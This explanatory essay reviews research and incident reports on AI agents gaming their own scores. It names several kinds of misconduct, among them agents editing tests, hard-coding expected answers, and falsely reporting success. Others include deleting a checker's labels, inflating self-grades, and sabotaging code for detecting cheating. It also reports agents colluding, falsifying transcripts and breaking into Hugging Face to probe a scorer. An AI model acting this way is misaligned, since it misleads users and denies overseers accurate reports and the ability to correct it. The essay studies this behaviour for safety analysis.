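A coding agent often has the tests for its work in the same folder as the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do with that access by altering the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require 5 where the instructions imply 4. The agents were told to follow the instructions over the tests and to leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

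GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. The agents cheated in four ways:

- editing the tests
- returning an object that claims to equal anything
- counting calls to a function so as to answer the same question differently the second time
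- recognising the test's inputs and returning whatever it expected

The first two corrupt the measurement, as wireheading does. The others leave the tests working, so they are ordinary reward hacking. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a function that converts dates. One of the function's 20 tests fails, and the agent can't find the bug, so it changes the expected value in that test and reports that all 20 tests pass. The user now has a broken function and misleading test results. The agent has earned no reward, because no program calculated one, and its model's weights haven't changed.

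Now suppose the developer later collects 100 such sessions for training and gives each a score of 1 if the tests passed at the end and 0 if they didn't. The agent repaired the function in 40 sessions, edited the test in 10, and failed in 50. The average score is 0.5, so training pushes the model towards each edited-test session with a strength of 0.5, the same as for an honest repair. The next version of the model will edit tests more often. If the developer reruns the original tests instead, the edited-test sessions score 0 and the average falls to 0.4, so training pushes the model away from each of them with a strength of 0.4.

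A reward-seeker that understood this would care about the chance, p, that its session will count towards training. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of finding the bug honestly, and expects nobody to rerun the original tests, editing the test raises its expected reward by 0.6p. If it also counts deceiving the user as a loss of 0.01, it will edit the test only when p is above about 1.7%.

The models in ImpossibleBench were no longer in training, so cheating couldn't earn them any reward. They may have believed it could, repeated a habit that had scored well in training, or taken passing the tests to be the task. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report a faulty test. The drop could mean that the model was trying to do what the user asked, but a reward-seeker might also take the stricter wording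 as a clue to what a grader would punish.

GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from real projects fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand the problem to a human. Much of the cheating probably happened because the model had no permitted way to stop. The same option changed the rate far less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

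### Scores in the prompt

Some programs show a model its earlier attempts at a task, with a score beside each, to help it do better next time. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Is Enough* that responses improve as these scored attempts accumulate, and they describe this as reinforcement learning without any change to the weights. If they are right, an agent that falsified the scores would mislead itself on later attempts.

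In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from the scores on their earlier attempts. They reversed the scores so that the best attempts looked like the worst, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. The models' improvement over repeated attempts hardly changed. In a stricter test with 360 pairings of a model and a programming task, true scores beat both the reversed and the random ones in only 14. In 213 pairings, seeing earlier attempts didn't help.

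The model seems mostly to have copied what it saw. In one experiment, 16.3% of a model's answers repeated one of its earlier attempts. Showing it those attempts, even without scores, raised the share to 34.3%. The repetition rate rose more for the lowest-scoring attempt than for the highest-scoring one.

Song and colleagues also found improvement when the model wrote the scores itself. They take this as a promising sign for self-improvement, but it fits Kwon and colleagues' result equally well, because if the scores hardly matter, it makes little difference who writes them. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, so larger ones might pay more attention to the scores. On present evidence, an agent that gave itself a perfect score in its prompt would gain no reward and would barely change its next answer.

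### Notes an agent keeps for itself

Memory can affect an agent across sessions, because many agents save notes about past jobs and a program adds the relevant ones to later prompts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for.

In one study, seven leading models received 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated behavior that had scored well in the history, against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent with a history of praise for reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

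The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 60% figure reflects how agents use a misleading memory, not how often they would build one. Shao and colleagues saw similar behaviour when agents built up memories in simulated conversations, but this method was harder to run at the scale needed to establish the effect statistically.

Those agents exploited an accurate record of past feedback, which is reward hacking. But an agent that writes its own notes could also falsify them. It could record a failed job as a success, or change an instruction from "fix the bug" to "report that the bug is fixed". Later sessions might follow the new instruction. This is about as close as an agent with fixed weights can come to the chess agent's command that changed its goal to "return 1".

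Notes alone can greatly change an agent's behavior. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from its own software repairs over three rounds, and its refusal rate on a set of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) later found that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against such shifts. Still, a user who finds a bad note can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to remove an unwanted behavior from a model's weights as reliably.

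### Ratings that become reward

A user's rating can change a model's weights, but only in a later version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding this signal was one of several changes that together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

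A chatbot can't click the thumbs-up button itself, but it can get users to click it by flattering them or by falsely claiming to have finished a job. It can do either without wanting high ratings. Flattery is reward hacking, because the ratings still record what users really thought of the answers. A false claim is closer to wireheading, because the user's rating is based on false evidence.

Before a release, OpenAI also tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at their clicks, among other measures. The people who tried this update liked it, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. If developers use the same signal to help train a model and then to approve it, the approval gives them little information about faults in the signal.

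### When every session may be training

The company Cursor makes a programming tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into reward, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. Cursor also trains Composer inside the same software that its customers use, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A model would therefore have little reason to treat training and use differently.

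Jackson and colleagues found two tricks that Composer had learned from this process. Cursor's training program originally discarded any session in which Composer sent a badly formatted tool call, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to send broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

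The broken commands come close to wireheading, because they kept the evidence of failure out of the reward calculation. If a success earned 1, a failure −1 and a discarded session 0, sending a broken command would have a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this deliberately, but the training method could have produced the same behaviour without any plan, because penalising failed attempts makes everything else more likely, including broken commands.

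Cursor fixed the first flaw by counting broken commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people depend on the work. In a trial, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages to an updated Composer. But Jackson and colleagues caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, so users' reactions alone had not corrected that flaw.

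A deployed agent in a product like this has a reward to corrupt, because what it does in a session can change its weights within hours. But Composer can influence only the data used to calculate the reward. Engineers write the reward program and decide when to release a new version.

### Agents that change their own code or weights

Much of an agent's ability comes from the code around the model, which supplies its tools and controls the loop it runs in. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, so the system can become more capable even though the weights stay fixed. If an agent can also change the code that scores it, it could tamper with that code as the cleaning robot could with its camera. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) experiments, an agent that edited its own supporting code got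 a high score from a checker without solving the problem.

Some experiments have also given agents access to their models' weights. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a coding agent that retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to train anything. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the researchers had asked it only to stop an application from giving wrong answers.

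In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. They blocked the usual training tools, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning. It could run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

When the model alone decided whether to submit its edit, its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a second setup, a program tested each edit once on reserved problems that the model couldn't read, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. It withdrew the edit in five of eight sessions, and its best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. The edited model reached its length limit mid-answer less often than the original, which had repeated one sentence 549 times on one problem.

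The result is preliminary. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and notes that every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. A smaller model in the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The experiment also provides little evidence about wireheading, because the model got no reward for a high practice score that didn't carry over to new problems.

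This table brings the signals together.

| Signal | Can the agent change it? | What changes if it does | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in its workspace | Yes, unless they are hidden or read-only | The record of success | Agents edited tests to pass impossible tasks (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Scores in its prompt | Yes, if it writes them itself | Its next answer, slightly | Models improved using scores they wrote themselves (Song and colleagues) |
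| Its own notes and instructions | Yes | Its later sessions, until someone deletes the notes | Agents repeated harmful actions with good past feedback (Shao and colleagues) |
| Users' ratings | Only through the user | A later version of the model | GPT-4o became a flatterer (OpenAI) |
| Reward from live use | Only through what its sessions record | The model's weights, within hours | Composer sent broken commands (Jackson and colleagues) |
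| Its supporting code | Yes, if it has permission | Its tools, and perhaps its checker | An agent satisfied a checker without solving the problem (*Darwin Godel Machine*) |
| Its own weights | Only if someone gives it access | The model itself | A model improved its own maths (Fan and colleagues) |

Nobody in these examples recorded an agent seizing the program that computes its own training reward.

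### Does the argument wait for systems that keep learning?

The wireheading argument doesn't apply to most language-model products today, because their weights are fixed. Such a model can falsify a test result, but it can't collect the endless reward that is supposed to make it lose interest in everything else. Fixed weights also stop the model from improving, except through notes and tools. An intelligence explosion would depend mainly on the process that trains the next model, so that is where wireheading could limit it.

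AI systems already do part of that work. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. If Anthropic asked such an agent to raise its successor's score and the agent corrupted the successor's grader, the successor would receive the false reward, while the agent would get only a false record of good research. A reward-seeking agent would gain from this only if its own session were later used for training or if it cared about the successor's score.

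Africa and Ting warn that a model might inflate its grades to influence deployment decisions or the choice of training data, even when no reward depends directly on those grades. A chain of models could therefore stop improving because its results were false, without any of them wireheading.

On the other reading, the argument will apply once systems learn continually and run their own training. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for the most capable models, though Cursor's updates already come close to it for one product. In October 2026 Google researchers published a method that moves what a model learns in use into its weights during a scheduled "sleep" phase, after which the model trains on examples it generated. People define the training rules for this method, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s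 Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

A model that learns from use therefore doesn't necessarily control its own training. It can influence its reward through its behaviour, as Composer did, and its developers can then repair the flaw. Only a model that can change the reward program or the rules for updating its weights would have the control that the wireheading argument assumes. The second reading is right about the direction of development, but continual learning alone doesn't give a model that control.

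### What would change the answer

What a deployed agent could tamper with depends first on whether its sessions are used for training and who can edit the program that scores them. A developer could train on every conversation and still keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach. A research agent with access to that program could corrupt training on thousands of later sessions with a single edit.

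It also depends on whether some test stays beyond the agent's reach. Fan and colleagues' reserved problems were such a test, and a clean copy of the original tests would be one in the date example. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues also want a person to approve every model that has changed itself. If self-improving systems wrote and graded all their own tests, a false success could pass from one generation to the next with nothing to contradict it.

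It is still unclear whether models act on the chance that a session will be used to train them. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues, who changed models' beliefs about graders by training them on invented documents. One copy of a model would learn that its developer trains on every coding session, and another that the developer deletes them all. Both would then get the same impossible tasks. If only the first copy edited the tests, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing reward, and frequent training on deployed sessions would give it a steady motive to tamper. If both copies edited the tests equally often, habit would be the more likely explanation. In that case, freezing the weights would not stop the cheating, but the model would have no reason to seize control of its training.

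## What have AI systems done when they could affect their own score or code?

Programs were corrupting their own scores decades before ChatGPT. One was Eurisko, which Stanford AI researcher Douglas Lenat built to make discoveries in fields from mathematics to war games. Eurisko could also change its own rules for making discoveries, so it was an early and modest attempt at recursive self-improvement.

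### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

Eurisko stored every idea as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number up to 1,000 that rated how useful the idea had been, and another slot identified the person or rule that had created it. Eurisko's heuristics, its rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, were stored the same way, so it could rate them, alter them and combine them into new ones.

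Lenat chose this design because his previous program, the Automated Mathematician, eventually produced few useful ideas. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how it started with 115 concepts from set theory and progressed to arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its ideas worth keeping fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that its heuristics were suited to sets rather than numbers, so he wanted a program that could improve its heuristics as it ran.

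One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made for itself, H59, quickly rose almost to the top of the Worth scale. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that at first nobody could see what H59 was doing so well. It was only adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could reach any safeguard he put there. He finally moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify.

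H59 fits the narrow definition of wireheading because it falsified the record that Eurisko used to rate it. But it was only a rule, with no model of the world and no aims. Eurisko tried many new rules and gave high ratings to those it linked with good results, so a rule that falsely linked itself with good results would get a high rating once it appeared.

Another faulty rule worked against itself by directing Eurisko to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first, which solved the problem.

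Eurisko continued to make progress despite H59. In 1981, it designed a fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured ships that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and Eurisko won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat took 60% of the credit for the first win, partly because he had removed the program's mistakes as it ran. Eurisko also designed a circuit component that computed two logical functions at once.

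Eurisko's attempts to improve its own code were limited by how poorly it programmed. It learned to replace one equality test with a faster one wherever it could, and Lenat reports that a few of these replacements helped but most were "downright bugs". He had also written the program's main control loop so that Eurisko could edit it, but its edits always caused faults.

### From flattery to tampering

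Unlike H59, a language model can read a scoring program and work out what it does. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study, tested whether a model that learns mild forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the score. An early task rewarded agreement with a user's political views, and a later one let the model mark unfinished checklist items as done. The researchers then put the model in a new setting where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

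The model edited the code in well under 1% of trials, and in a few of those it also tried to hide the change. It had never practised this, so the behavior must have carried over from the earlier tasks. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had built the series to encourage cheating, so the study shows that gaming early tasks can lead to tampering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

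### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave models direct control of their reward in an experiment published in November 2025. They first proved when an agent should prefer this control to doing its task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work never earns more than r on average, and there is an action that always produces a reward of 1. An agent that uses this action at every step receives the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step gets at most r at that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Manipulating the reward is therefore better by at least

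1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is always positive, however patient the agent is. If honest work earns 0.2, each honest step gives up at least 0.8.

The proof assumes that the manipulation is always available and works immediately. The software-writing AI in the earlier example needed 10 steps to tamper with its reward, and this delay was enough to keep it working once it was doing well.

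Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds on a set of 100 examples under each of three conditions:

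- **Control.** The model answers, and an outside score sets its reward.
- **Honest.** The model answers and then grades itself, but only the outside score counts.
- **Selfgrade.** The model answers and then grades itself, and its own grade is the reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them must come from the link between the grade and the reward.

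When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, its reward rose to nearly 1.0, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under outside grading, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not.

Separating the grade from the reward removed some of the inflation but left much of the overconfidence. Part of the remaining gap may come from ROUGE, which can give a low score to a sensible summary worded differently from the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where each answer is clearly right or wrong, the models in the honest condition inflated their grades very little or graded themselves too low. When the grade set the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20, far less than on summaries.

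Llama got worse at summaries because training changes the weights only when a reward differs from the recent average. Suppose the average is 0.6 and Llama grades its own poor summary 0.9. Training then makes both the summary and the generous grade more likely, with a strength of 0.3, the difference between the grade and the average. Once nearly every grade is 1, the average is also nearly 1, so training has almost no effect and no longer improves Llama's summaries.

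Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the conclusion of the wireheading argument, because a system that could set its own reward stopped getting better at its task. It stopped improving because the training program no longer gave it any information about summaries, not because it lost interest in them.

Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat cheating and learning as separate ways to earn reward. A simpler explanation is that a model that grades itself 1 receives the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one, so training creates no pressure to keep or lose its arithmetic skill.

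Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two small models and one very simple form of tampering. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so in ways that are harder to notice. The experiment also gave the models control of the reward from the start, so it can't show whether a model would try to get that control.

### Cheating in a developer's own training tasks

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a setup closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained the model on real programming tasks from Claude's training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

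The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful intentions. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

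The model interfered with work that might have exposed cheating like its own, which is evidence against the idea that cheating makes models content and passive. It may have been protecting its reward, but the sabotage could also have come from a general tendency to act like a dishonest AI, which training had strengthened by rewarding dishonest solutions. The researchers chose tasks that were vulnerable to cheating and explained the tricks to the model, so the 12% figure does not describe the models that Anthropic sells.

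### An agent that rewrites its own code

In these three experiments, a training program changed the model's weights. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let an agent rewrite the code around a fixed model. The agent started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. Instead of requiring a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, Zhang and colleagues tested new versions on a set of programming tasks.

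The system keeps an archive of every working version. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers and versions with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Weak versions also stay, because some lead to better ones later.

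Over 80 rounds, the agent improved its editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues ran one search on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and another on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents on the other benchmark and with other models.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
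|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, where the first search ran | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, where the second search ran | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The transfer results are the best evidence that most of the gain was real, since tricks that exploited one benchmark probably wouldn't have helped on another. But the gain in the transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was small.

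Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes. This version improved at first but soon levelled off. The result suggests that better agents were also better at making the next improvement, which an intelligence explosion requires. But the system couldn't change its language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

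The cheating occurred in a separate run. When a conversation got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented results as plain text instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault.

Each version of the agent was scored on three tasks. A task earned up to 1 point if the log showed no invented tool use, and up to 2 if the model had also used a real tool every time. The agent's code wrote special labels into the log whenever it ran a real tool. A checker then searched the model's own text for those labels, which would show that the model was imitating a tool.

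One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving the logs and removing invented tool use from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by deleting the code that wrote the labels, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but the checker could not detect it without the labels.

This is wireheading in the narrow sense, because the change destroyed the evidence the checker relied on. It is less clear whether the agent intended this. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agent, and a comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log. An attempt to tidy the log might have led to the same edit.

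Selecting by score can produce this result without any intention to cheat. If one edit in 100 happened to disable the checker, a run of 150 edits, like this one, would have about a 78% chance of including at least one such edit. Each version with the checker disabled would then score high and be more likely to become a parent. But chance was probably not the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues also found that versions gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code.

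Some other systems let agents edit more of their own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, as able to change both the code that does the work and the procedure that modifies them, and reports gains from them in several fields. Gödel Agent does this by altering its program while it runs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Lenat had to do the opposite with Eurisko, putting some code out of its reach to stop it from cheating. If an agent can edit the procedure that decides which changes to keep, a change like H59 could alter that decision directly.

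### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a model a set of software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In some cases, the model extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

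METR calculated the time horizon three times:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The way METR counts cheating can change its estimate of a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The estimated horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

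METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The highest counts work the model didn't do. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol performs roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark results provided by OpenAI, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. So the model that METR caught cheating most was highly capable, but not clearly the most capable.

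METR also warns that if later models seem to cheat much less than this one, they might only have become better at hiding it. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment. METR adds that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can affect how often a model cheats.

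OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The agents that tried to understand their scorer

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents put far more effort into cheating than their tasks seemed to require. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must use a known flaw to break into software and return a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another.

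METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because nobody could use the flaw in question to break in. They therefore looked for a way to pass without solving the task. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct secret string for any task in the benchmark. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, puts the time at four hours.

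The agents kept working after they had the string because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work to see how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for ways around this check. They tried to replace the target with one that was easier to break into, alter the records, and interfere with the grading. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified passages, all of them small.

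The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR also understands that OpenAI had never used the check the agents feared, so the string they already had would probably have been enough.

Unlike the idle machine of the Lebowski theorem, these agents kept working. They had a way to cheat almost at once, but they doubted that it would count, so they built tools, divided up the work and broke into another company's systems. One agent coordinated others, sending about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. METR traced the work of 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents back to this coordinator. The software-writing AI in the earlier example also worked hard before it cheated, because it expected its developers to check. However, the agents in July gained information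 and access but did not become more intelligent.

The agents' motives are unclear. They were being tested rather than trained, so passing may not have earned them any reward. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, but some of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and may have hoped the group would find a way to erase the evidence.

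METR's account also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else of importance except where the text notes it.

### Did cheating stop any system from improving?

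Cheating interfered with improvement in two cases, though no system in these studies got a perfect score and then lost its motive to improve. Llama stopped learning to write summaries because its inflated grades left the training program nothing to learn from. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's separate run, one version deleted the labels and got the highest possible score, so no honest version could beat it. A team that looked only at the scores would have chosen the version that deleted the labels over the one that had partly fixed the fault.

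Both were failures of measurement. Such failures can hold back successive systems even if none of them wants reward, but they would be easier to correct than a change of motive. If Llama were given an outside grade again, training would push it towards better summaries. But an agent that preferred its corrupted reward would have a reason to resist the correction.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models cheat more, but it is not conclusive. The model in the 2024 study edited its reward code in well under 1% of trials, while two years later a much more capable model cheated often enough to make METR's measurement unreliable. But these were different tests with different opportunities to cheat, so they do not form a trend. If cheating does rise with capability, there could be more than one reason. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and heavy training on automatically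 scored tasks may increase both programming skill and reward hacking.

Researchers could use the Darwin Gödel Machine to test directly whether cheating stops self-improvement. They could run the same search twice, once with the scoring code protected and once with it editable, and measure every version on tasks that neither search could see. If results on those tasks levelled off only in the second run, cheating would have stopped the improvement.

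Existing studies don't show whether a self-improving AI would wirehead instead of continuing to improve, because people stepped in whenever they found the cheating. Lenat moved part of Eurisko's code to where the program couldn't change it, and Zhang and colleagues read the altered log code and recognised the trick. Nobody knows what Eurisko would have discovered if Lenat had left the heuristic H59 in place.

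## Do developers and competition remove systems that wirehead?

Eurisko had a rule that took credit for other rules' work. Lenat wanted discoveries and this rule made none, so he moved some of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach. The selection reply to the wireheading argument, based on cases like this, is that developers will repair or discard systems that satisfy themselves, because they do no useful work, leaving the systems that keep working.

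Even if many systems would take the shortcut, the reply is that some systems able to carry an intelligence explosion forward would not, contrary to the argument's fifth premise. Yampolskiy reported the view that nobody would have a reason to invest in machines that wirehead. But if one design in ten keeps working, investors can fund that one.

### How selection would work

The process has five steps:

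1. **Variation.** Developers train many versions of a model with different data, graders and settings, and the versions behave differently.
2. **Tests.** A version that has given up on its tasks scores badly on any test it can't corrupt.
3. **Release decisions.** Developers retrain or drop the versions that fail, and sell one that passes.
4. **Users.** If a released model does poor work, its users switch to another.
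5. **Rivals.** A laboratory whose models don't work loses the income it needs to train the next ones, while its competitors gain it.

The next round of training starts from the versions that survived, so the process doesn't need a machine immune to wireheading. In the earlier example, each generation had a 10% chance of stalling, so a single line of machines had about a 35% chance of getting through ten generations. Suppose developers notice every stall and can make up to three attempts at each generation. The chance that all three attempts stall is 0.1%, which raises the line's chance of getting through all ten generations to about 99%.

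This calculation assumes that a new attempt doesn't repeat the old fault and that developers always notice a stall. If they notice only half of the stalls, and an unnoticed stall ends the line, the chance falls to about 58%.

Salib expects selection to start during training, when AIs that show outward signs of wireheading early on "will be discarded". This is one of his three reasons why training usually gives an AI a goal that merely correlated with reward. The second is that many different aims earn the same reward in training, and an AI that happens to start with one of them will keep improving at it. The third is that an abstract goal is hard to plan around. A person can easily decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about how many descendants each choice will produce.

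If Salib is right, selection leaves AIs that pursue goals other than reward, but those goals may still not be the ones their developers wanted. He concedes in a footnote that discarding the obvious cases makes deceptive reward hacking less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The best figures come from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. In one case, Anthropic asked it for a function that calculates integrals and planted an error in the fourth test. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function, failed the fourth test, and then wrote in the expected answers for all four. It told the user that the function was finished and passed every test.

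While training Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic watched more closely for such behaviour and trained human reviewers to recognise it. It repaired training tasks that were easy to cheat, changed the instructions to match what the grader rewarded, and made the reward harder to game. It also ran tests for cheating throughout training as an early warning. By Anthropic's count, Opus 4 hard-coded expected answers 67% less often than Sonnet 3.7 on average, and Sonnet 4 69% less often.

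| Where Anthropic measured cheating | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on, judged by an automatic monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| One training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
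| Another training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

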